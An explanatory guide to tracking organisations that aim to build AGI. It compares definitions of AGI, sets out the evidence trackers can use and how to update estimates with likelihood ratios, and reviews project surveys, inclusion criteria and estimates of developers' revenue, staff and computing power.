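# Tracking who is building artificial general intelligence and judging their chances of success

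## What there is to track and what counts as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, traces the phrase to a little-noticed 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. A few years later Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, proposed the same term for machines that could handle a wide range of problems, rather than programs that did one thing well. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Several leading AI companies today give AGI as their goal.

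Outsiders cannot watch these companies at work, but they can collect the traces the work leaves, decide what each trace is evidence of, and revise their estimates. They first need a definition of artificial general intelligence, because the companies do not share one.

### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defined AGI in terms of jobs in its 2018 charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

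Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, has a more demanding definition. Speaking to Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he described a system with physical skill and every human cognitive capability, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026) shortens this to AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

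Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a median-human version in March 2026. As Kahn describes it, they divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and compare an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. The system must match the median person on all ten.

Who looks close to AGI depends on which of these definitions one uses. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, a gap that the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*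 (2026).

Under the charter's wording, OpenAI has at least a case for calling Astra AGI. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Under the median-human wording, the weakest of the ten faculties determines whether a model qualifies, so brilliance at mathematics or programming hardly helps. OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scored 57% on a similar ten-part scale, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors based on the abilities of a well-educated adult.

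By Hassabis's definition, nobody has built AGI yet. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" and that AGI was five to ten years off. By October he expected it in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Because his definition includes control of a body, a developer with a robotics programme looks closer than one that works only with text and code. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, one enthusiast's running tally, also requires a body and gives a crude illustration. He raised his count from 97% to 98% in July 2026 because of a Google DeepMind model for humanoid robots, but had not raised it for Grok 4, a leading language model of the year before. The percentages are one man's judgement and deserve little weight, but they show how the choice of definition affects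 whose work counts as progress.

Other definitions of AGI produce different leaders. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for work that a person can do at a computer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so an early chatbot counts as general even though it is barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to reporting by The Information that Kahn summarises. OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and burned through $8 billion in cash, so it is far from AGI by that measure.

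The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. In that survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

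### Aim, effort, capability and chance of success

Four separate questions are easy to confuse: whether an organisation says it wants to build AGI, what resources it puts into the attempt, what its systems can do, and how likely it is to succeed.

People can aim to build AGI before they have much money or a working system. In the 1990s, when funding and interest in the field had dwindled, Ben Goertzel and a few others still held that ambition. He told Musser that people considered anyone who talked of building thinking machines "a nutcase". Legg put AGI on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, when the company was little more than that plan and its three founders. A list based only on working systems would have left DeepMind out, but its declared aim alone gave no reason to rank it above any other hopeful.

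A company can also work on AGI without saying so in its annual report. *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, by Caporal, describes how the investment-advice company Motley Fool searched US securities filings for AGI and related terms. Of 515 large listed companies, 437 mentioned AI in their annual reports of 2026, but only Meta used AGI-related language. A word search of annual reports would therefore miss Alphabet, even though it owns Google DeepMind, one of the oldest AGI projects, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has talked on a podcast about AGI arriving shortly after 2030.

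Some of the money behind an AGI project appears in other companies' accounts. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023, so a tracker who counted only OpenAI's earnings would have badly underestimated what it could spend. Developers' stated aims also change. When OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described them as a turn away from AGI and towards present-day questions of power.

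Tests can show how capable a model is on a particular date, but forecasting an organisation's chance of success also requires judging whether present methods can lead to AGI and whether the organisation can and will keep funding the attempt. Hassabis helped to build one of the strongest laboratories in the world, yet he told Kantrowitz that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs. A capable organisation might also withdraw. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI kept that promise, its own chance of finishing first would fall sharply, even though its models would be as good as before.

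### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Most of today's are large language models. Each is built around a neural network, which uses a very long list of adjustable numbers (parameters) to turn an input into an output.

Developers start with pre-training. They have the network guess the next word in a piece of text, then adjust its parameters to make the right word slightly more probable. They repeat this a vast number of times, using an enormous quantity of text. To get good at the task, the network has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world.

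Every guess and correction is arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They use the word "compute" for both the computing work and the capacity to do it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred million billion billion operations) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a summary of a review of the scientific evidence.

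Developers keep buying more compute because of scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's predictions as its parameters and training data grow. Those two quantities together determine the compute needed. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) estimates the cost. The training compute of leading models had been doubling every six months, or growing 16-fold every two years. Chips become about twice as efficient in that time, so spending has to grow by the remaining factor of 8, which is nearly a tripling every year. Algorithms also improved by about 2.5 times a year. Combined with the fourfold annual growth in compute, that gives a tenfold yearly rise in what Korinek calls effective compute. His figures stop in 2024, but spending that grows this fast is hard to hide, which makes this kind of research very visible.

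Pre-training produces a network that can continue text but can't yet do tasks reliably, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. A large part of this is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a faulty program, let it make many attempts, score them, and adjust its parameters to make whatever led to success more probable. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers have also found that a model does better when it uses more compute on intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits this technique with significant gains in mathematics, coding and science.

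When training ends, the developer freezes the parameters and releases the model. This gives trackers a named, dated version to test, but the arrangement may not last. Cursor, which makes programming software, has used its customers' reactions to retrain its coding model and ship a new version as often as every five hours.

The process leaves traces at each stage:

- **Chips and power.** OpenAI said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of this arithmetic, at its Stargate site in Texas. An installation of that size needs land, buildings, a large electricity supply and suppliers who record the sales.
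- **Money.** Funding rounds, contracts and securities filings show some of what a developer can spend.
- **Staff.** Hiring gives away intentions. In April 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for a research scientist to work on what comes after AGI.
- **Papers.** These were once the best window on the field, but OpenAI warned in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. A lack of papers is therefore poor evidence of a lack of progress.
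- **Products and test results.** They come closest to showing capability, though mostly for models that a developer has chosen to release.

Chips and money are mainly evidence of effort. A count of processors at a site does not show how the developer divides them between pre-training, post-training and serving customers, let alone how capable the resulting models are.

### Who does the tracking

Research institutes do much of the systematic tracking. Epoch AI collects data on models and the compute behind them, and METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Sarma and colleagues list Apollo Research and RAND among the other bodies that evaluate capabilities. The results are mainly useful for establishing trends that others can check.

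Governments want to know when to act. Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models, but what they can see is limited. The American review before release is voluntary and does not grant approval, and Europe has no pre-release check (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Sarma and colleagues advise officials to set triggers for their plans in advance. One of their examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research, which should make any government that had counted on a long wait revise its assumptions.

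Investors track the same companies to decide where to put money. Their decisions are also evidence, since share prices and funding rounds reflect the expectations of people with money at stake. Korinek recommends watching markets for that reason, but warns that they are noisy and prone to booms and busts. Journalists report facts that companies would rather keep private, such as the profit clause in the Microsoft contract. They also report what companies want known, such as Brockman's remarks at a press briefing, and a reader has to distinguish between the two. Developers also watch each other. OpenAI, for example, has promised to assist a leading rival, and would need to estimate that rival's chances to keep its promise.

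Independence is a recurring worry. Sarma and colleagues sensibly want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of their study, while human researchers directed and checked the work.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

Suppose a tracker thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has an unreleased model far better than its public one. A newspaper then reports that such a model exists. How much should the tracker raise the estimate?

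The answer depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that newspapers would print such a report in 60% of cases where the model exists and in 20% of cases where it does not. The ratio is 3. The tracker converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts back:

- starting odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
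- new odds: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75
- new probability: 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.43, or 43%

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such situations, the model exists in 20, and newspapers report it in 12 of those. In the other 80 it does not exist, but newspapers still report it in 16. Of the 28 reports, 12 are true, which is 43%. So even after a fairly good report, the claim is more likely false than true, because it was improbable to begin with.

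An equally good second report from a separate source would multiply the odds by 3 again, to 2.25, or 69%. If the second newspaper copied the first, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 43%. Counting the same leak twice is an easy mistake to make in this work.

The ratio also shows why a striking statement can be weak evidence. Brockman might well announce the AGI era if OpenAI had reached AGI, but as president of a company with a new product to sell, he might well announce it even if it hadn't. If the chances of the announcement are 90% and 60% in those two cases, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability that OpenAI has reached AGI rises only from 20% to 27%.

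Evidence can also lower an estimate. Hassabis suggested to Kantrowitz that if AGI really were around the corner, a company would hardly bother with advertising, which OpenAI was then planning to introduce in ChatGPT. He was claiming that the advertising plan has a ratio below 1. He has a point, but the ratio is probably not far below 1, because a company that burns billions of dollars a year needs income whatever it believes about AGI. Hassabis also competes with OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his claim.

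Readers can also run the arithmetic backwards to estimate how strong an expert considered the evidence behind a change of mind. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after researchers used AI to produce a burst of scientific results, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. His odds rose from 1 to 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. If those results were his only reason, he judged them a little less than twice as probable if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it does not.

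## Deciding which organisations to follow

A tracker can only estimate the chances of organisations on the list, so the first step is to draw one up. This involves deciding where to search, what criteria an organisation must meet, what to record about each one, and when to look again. Leaving out an organisation that belongs on the list is worse than including one that doesn't, because an omission gives the organisation a zero chance of success without anyone noticing, while a wrong inclusion only wastes a few hours of checking.

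### Two surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, has twice tried to list every active AGI project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. Baum reviewed 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar and followed up the leads he found. The institute said the 99-page survey took several months.

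The 45 projects were in 30 countries, though almost all were in the United States or allied countries. Most belonged to companies or universities, most published their source code, and few had military connections. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain. All six Chinese projects were small, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute pointed out that some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly.

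*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search, adding Crunchbase (a directory of start-ups), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. A project qualified if it described its work as AGI, or did research towards something that people consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). It also had to show some activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The activity did not have to show progress, since the real work might be private. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

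They made one large exception, leaving out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless those projects explicitly said that they were trying to build AGI. They did this because there were too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one, and including them would have swamped the rest of the list.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active projects, led from 23 countries and with a presence in 37. They recorded the same seven attributes as Baum had.

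| Attribute | How they recorded it | Result for the 72 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Type of host; a few projects had two | 39 private companies, 15 universities, 6 listed companies, 6 non-profits, 3 governments, 7 with no host |
| Source code | Open, on request or unavailable | 33 open, 5 on request, 34 unavailable |
| Military connections | Any link, including a research grant | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 undetermined |
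| Country | One lead country, plus partners | 32 led from the United States, 5 from China, 4 from Britain |
| Stated goals | Explicit statements only; several allowed | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit, 18 unspecified; a few had other goals |
| Safety of AGI | Dedicated work, acknowledgement, dismissal or unknown | 18 dedicated work, 12 acknowledgement, 4 dismissal, 38 unknown |
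| Size | Mainly full-time staff, from about 5 or fewer to 50 or more | 30 small, 23 small to medium, 13 medium, 2 medium to large, 4 large |

Some of these attributes are more reliable than others. A project's country is usually easy to establish, but its goals are harder to determine. Forty-five of the projects were in for-profit companies, yet only three gave profit as a goal. The nine military connections mostly involved basic research, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign that any armed force was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. However, they used only published material, which would not include a classified programme.

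The number of active AGI projects grew by only two between 2017 and 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 projects in 2020, 60% more than the 45 in the 2017 count, but most of that increase came from better searching. When they applied their new methods to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then. Thirteen of those had stopped by 2020 and 15 new ones had started. Anyone who changes their search methods needs to recount earlier years before reporting a trend.

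The second survey added 39 projects to the list, of which 26 came from Crunchbase, GitHub or readers. Nearly all the additions were small, and none was larger than medium. A fairly quick search therefore finds the big projects that fit the inclusion rule, and months of further work mostly add small teams with a website.

Fitzgerald and colleagues call their total a lower bound. They searched mainly in English. They also found six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public presence until later, and inferred that about six more might be without a public presence in 2020. They admit that deciding which projects count as AGI is partly a matter of judgement, and other researchers might have chosen differently. They recorded each project's size as a rough indicator of its ability to build AGI, but warned that size could be misleading.

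### How the 2020 list has aged

A project's size was a misleading guide to its chances of success. Of the four projects rated large in 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI are among the leaders in late 2026. The other two were the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss project that also simulated brains, and both have ended.

Four more entries belonged to Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, which now train their own general-purpose models. So two of the 72 projects (3%) became leading developers themselves, and even a generous count that includes these four reaches only six (8%).

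Not all the others came to nothing. ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theory of human thought with software to simulate it, and was never competing to build a product. Vicarious, a San Francisco company and one of the two medium-to-large projects, became part of Google. Its co-founder Dileep George now leads an AGI research programme at the Astera Institute with more than $1 billion committed to it, according to Goertzel's *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. Academic projects often stopped because the professor in charge retired or took another job.

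The omissions are more instructive. Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI are missing from the 2020 list because they did not exist yet. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered Google Brain but rejected it as "not sufficiently focused on AGI", since it worked mainly on machine learning. Yet its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023. Fitzgerald and colleagues also looked carefully at Alibaba, Amazon and Apple and found no AGI projects, but Alibaba now develops the Qwen models.

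ByteDance, Xiaomi and Zhipu were also in business in 2020, but none is among the 72. This may be partly because the search was in English, and partly because most people knew ByteDance for video apps and Xiaomi for phones.

The researchers found Google Brain but their inclusion rule kept it off the list, so a longer search would not have added it. They recognised this risk, writing that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning. The rule was reasonable for a survey with limited staff, but it excluded most of the work that led to today's frontier models.

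### Stated aims and trained models as criteria

A stated aim is the easiest criterion to check, but it admits many irrelevant projects. Besides the 72 projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded 39 that claimed a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it. One was a program that plays checkers, and another was a Python library for handling dates and times, which its author had tagged as AGI on GitHub. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some people used the term to attract attention.

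The term "AGI" has become much more fashionable since then. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as a once-fringe idea that became a rallying cry for the leading laboratories and now appears in their marketing. DeepMind's declaration in 2010 that it aimed to build AGI set it apart from almost everyone else in computing. The same declaration today has a likelihood ratio much closer to 1, because many organisations would make it whether or not they were seriously trying to build AGI.

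Searching for exact words also misses organisations that use different ones. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* lists companies that have stated an intention to develop AGI. It includes Anthropic, even though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and talks of "powerful AI" instead. A program that searches for "AGI" may leave out Anthropic, which a reader who understands what Amodei means will include.

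US securities filings provide a larger test of the criterion. The Motley Fool, whose search of annual reports picked out Meta and missed Alphabet, also searched every other kind of filing from January 2023 to 14 October 2026. It looked for "AGI", "superintelligence" and three related terms, and counted them only where a company was discussing its own business. Caporal reports that 29 companies used the terms this way, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025. Two companies did so in the second quarter of 2025, and 11 did in the second quarter of 2026.

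The 29 would make a poor list of AGI projects. Seven are large companies (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD, CrowdStrike and SpaceX), and Alphabet was again missing. Amazon and AMD qualified because they filed press releases containing OpenAI's standard description of its own mission. Nvidia quoted the chairman of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Microsoft described its contractual rights to OpenAI's models, which run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Only Meta connected the language to its own spending.

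The kind of document also matters, because a mention of AGI in some filings is close to advertising. Twenty of the 29 companies used the language only in offering documents or in press releases attached to an 8-K, the form on which US companies announce news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 8-K filings on AI and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive.

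Annual reports are more sober, but their wording can become routine. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, often in generic terms. If mentions of AGI spread in the same way, finding one in an annual report will soon mean less than it does now.

Epoch AI selects companies by what they make, regardless of their declared aims. Its company database covers developers for whom training their own models is a core business priority (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Documentation*). Among these, Epoch prioritised companies whose models were near the frontier or that were among the most commercially significant. It left out companies that mainly build products on other people's models, rent out computers, make chips or sell data. Epoch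 says it had no formal criteria.

This rule includes Anthropic and excludes AMD, regardless of how Amodei describes his goal or what AMD's press releases contain. It also produces a list short enough for a small team to keep up to date. The database had seven companies in September 2025, compared with 72 projects in the 2020 survey. But the rule excludes companies that have not yet released a model, and a company's status under it can change. The documentation cites Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as a company that uses third-party models, but Anysphere now retrains a coding model of its own.

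### The field in late 2026

Five large American developers have released general-purpose models and belong on any list: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has a daily archive of job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic, updated on 25 November 2026, and an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The evidence on Meta is more mixed. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst who thought its Llama models had "seemingly stalled", but Meta told investors in its January 2026 annual report that it was already investing in superintelligence.

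At least six Chinese developers train general-purpose models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu specialise in AI, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi support their AI work with large businesses in online shopping, video and electronics. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, is an example of why they matter. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index of cyber-security ability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch also estimated that China's six leading AI firms, not necessarily the six named here, earned about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

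Mistral, in Paris, also trains its own models, many of them open-weight. It belongs on the list under Epoch's rule, though more for its commercial importance in Europe than for its closeness to the frontier.

Some young companies have a declared aim and famous founders but offer little that a tracker can test. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In August 2025 Fortune placed both among the companies pursuing AGI and superintelligence. That description is more than a year old and the field changes quickly, so a tracker should check both companies again before relying on it.

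A last group doubts that language models are the main route to AGI. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called them an "off-ramp" on the way there. He left Meta to found a company that works on world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

Ben Goertzel's Hyperon project has a different design. It is built around a network-structured database that holds language, logic and numbers together. Separate programs use probabilities to reason over this database, and decide which parts of it deserve attention. Language models play a supporting role. Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 to supply infrastructure for this kind of work, and in 2026 he announced a new organisation, OpenBGI, to deploy the result. In one article, he says that human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months, but could easily take 36 to 48. He also appeals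 for managers, researchers and investors, because the organisation that is to deploy the technology "is not yet built".

Goertzel's forecast deserves a heavy discount because he is recruiting for the project it favours, but his project still belongs on the list. The 2020 survey included many unusual designs and excluded most deep learning. Listing only companies with strong language models would be the opposite mistake, because a tracker would have nothing to report if progress came from somewhere else.

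Trackers also need to avoid counting the same effort twice. Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, which had separate entries in the 2020 survey, and OpenBGI would add a third. A sensible rule is one entry for each group of people who control a common budget, with mergers, owners and partners recorded beside it. Under this rule, Google gets a single entry for Google DeepMind, while Microsoft and OpenAI remain separate despite their contract.

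### Four tests applied to six organisations

Suppose a tracker had to choose a single test. The table applies four simple ones to six organisations in late 2026:

- **Stated aim:** the words "AGI" or "superintelligence" appear in the organisation's own statements or filings.
- **Resources:** its revenue is at least a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.
- **Results:** it has released a general-purpose model no more than about a year behind the best.
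- **Activity:** it has shown visible work on AI in the past year.

| Organisation | Stated aim | Resources | Results | Activity | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Follow closely |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Follow closely |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | Watch |
| OpenBGI | Yes | No | No | Yes | Watch |
| AMD | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Leave out |
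| Vicarious | Yes | No | No | No | Mark as closed |

If a stated aim of building AGI were the only criterion, the list would include AMD, because a press release contains OpenAI's mission statement, and Vicarious, because its old web pages have outlasted the company. The list might also leave out Anthropic, which clearly belongs on it.

A test based on revenue again includes AMD, which sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year. It excludes Zhipu, because even six leading Chinese firms combined only just reach the threshold. It also excludes Safe Superintelligence and OpenBGI, which have little or nothing to sell. A test based on money raised would suit start-ups better, but it would still favour suppliers and rich companies with other interests.

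The results test wrongly includes none of these six, and it would be the best choice for a tracker that could use only one test. But it reacts late. It omits both organisations on the watch list and would include Safe Superintelligence only once the company released something, by which time the tracker would have missed everything leading up to the release.

Choosing organisations by their activity excludes Vicarious but includes AMD and thousands of other companies that do something with AI. It is also unfair to secretive companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which could pass or fail depending on whether a job advertisement counts as work.

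Two lists work better than one. An organisation goes on the main list if it passes both the results and activity tests, as Anthropic and Zhipu do. It goes on the watch list if it states the aim as its own and shows some current sign of a team or money behind the statement. OpenBGI only just qualifies. Safe Superintelligence is a borderline case, but the tracker should keep it because leaving out a relevant organisation is a worse error than including an irrelevant one. AMD fails because the aim in its filing is OpenAI's, and Vicarious fails because it is no longer a separate company.

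For each entry, the tracker should record the test the organisation passed, the source, the date to which the evidence applies and the date of the next review. It should also follow the database by You and colleagues in giving each figure a confidence grade and keeping the figure's date separate from the source's publication date. Rejected and closed organisations should stay in the file with the reason, as they did in the appendices of the 2020 survey. Without the survey's entry on Google Brain, readers could not tell whether Fitzgerald and colleagues had overlooked it or rejected it.

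Three years is too long to wait between reviews. Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 15, or about a fifth, had started since 2017. Reviewing the main list every three months and the watch list every six is manageable. A strong model from an unlisted organisation, a merger, or the departure of senior researchers to start a company should prompt an immediate check. Because Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI all appeared within three years of a careful survey, the list should also include an entry for organisations not yet named, with a probability above zero.

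## Estimating money, computing power and staff

Once an organisation is on the list, a tracker can estimate how much money, computing power and staff it has. Developers publish few of these figures regularly, so outsiders work from press reports, company filings, electricity figures and satellite photographs. Epoch AI does this most systematically and lets anyone use its data. It keeps separate datasets on companies' finances and staff, the chips they use, large data centres and job advertisements.

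### Revenue and funding

By November 2026, Epoch AI's AI Companies dataset had grown to 11 companies. It lists 74 reports of revenue, 49 funding rounds, 51 staff counts and 14 figures for spending on compute. The figures come from company statements and from established news outlets, which often rely on insiders or leaked documents. Epoch AI grades an entry "Confident" if an official source gives a specific figure, "Likely" if a credible outlet reports it from insiders, and "Uncertain" if the source is weaker. It does not attach a percentage error to the grades. Epoch AI warns that no single entry is completely reliable, because companies sometimes make false claims and use different accounting methods.

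Most press reports about an AI company's revenue give a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. If the company is growing quickly, its run rate is much higher than its revenue in any past year. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Multiplying the third-quarter figure by four gives a run rate of $67.8 billion, nearly double Anthropic's actual revenue of about $35 billion in the 12 months to September.

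These accounts can also be used to check a leak. On 17 August Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue was $46.2 billion in the second quarter and $67.8 billion in the third, which roughly correspond to the run rates in mid-May and mid-August. If revenue grew steadily between those dates, the run rate at the end of July was about $64 billion, within a few per cent of the leaked figure.

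A leaked figure for OpenAI was less accurate. In late September, news outlets put the company's annualized revenue near $70 billion, but Epoch AI now records $50 billion. The Financial Times found that the higher figure came from an investor's analysis that included revenue that OpenAI's cloud partners kept.

Anthropic and OpenAI also record sales through partners differently in their own accounts. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's model, Claude, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the partner's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its own method would have cut Anthropic's run rate in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion. The same proportional cut would reduce Anthropic's $67.8 billion to about $50 billion, the same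 as OpenAI's figure. OpenAI has an interest in making its rival look smaller, and the proportion may have changed since. Even so, the unadjusted numbers don't show that Anthropic sells more than OpenAI.

Announced investments are also easy to misread. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI opened new data centres. In December Nvidia's finance chief said the companies still had no definitive agreement, and Epoch AI now describes the deal as probably cancelled or on hold. A tracker should add up only completed rounds and leave out employees' sales of existing shares, which bring the company no money.

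### Staff and job advertisements

Staff numbers are hard to estimate. Epoch AI tries to count only full-time, permanent employees, leaving out temporary workers such as people who prepare training data. It counts everyone at OpenAI but only the Google DeepMind part of Google, so it may miss Google salespeople and support staff whose counterparts at OpenAI are included. Sources also disagree about OpenAI, with market-research firms putting its staff since the end of 2023 at about twice the number in media reports.

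An error of that size affects anything calculated from the staff count. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May 2026 at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, both higher than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of large listed companies. If OpenAI had twice as many employees as the media reports suggest, its figure would be about half as large.

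Job advertisements give an idea of what a company plans to do next. Epoch AI archives those of OpenAI and Anthropic daily, and in one analysis of the two companies' careers pages it found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both. OpenAI was also advertising 21 jobs in chip design, while Anthropic, which had no chip project, was advertising none. But 20 open jobs might belong to a large team that is growing or to one that doesn't exist yet, and a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or to nobody. Advertisements are useful for spotting a new project early, but not for estimating its size.

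### Chips in use

AI developers use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of simple 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures what a chip could do at full speed, which is more than it does in practice.

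Epoch's AI Chip Users dataset estimates how much of this capacity each developer has for research, training and serving customers, no matter who owns the chips. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because it disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that this figure covers only the computing equipment, and a 10% chance that it covers whole buildings, including cooling. It then converts the power added each year into chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time and the power each one needs.

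Because these inputs are all uncertain, Epoch repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values. The middle result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 90% of the results lie between 1.25 and 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. But for the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more.

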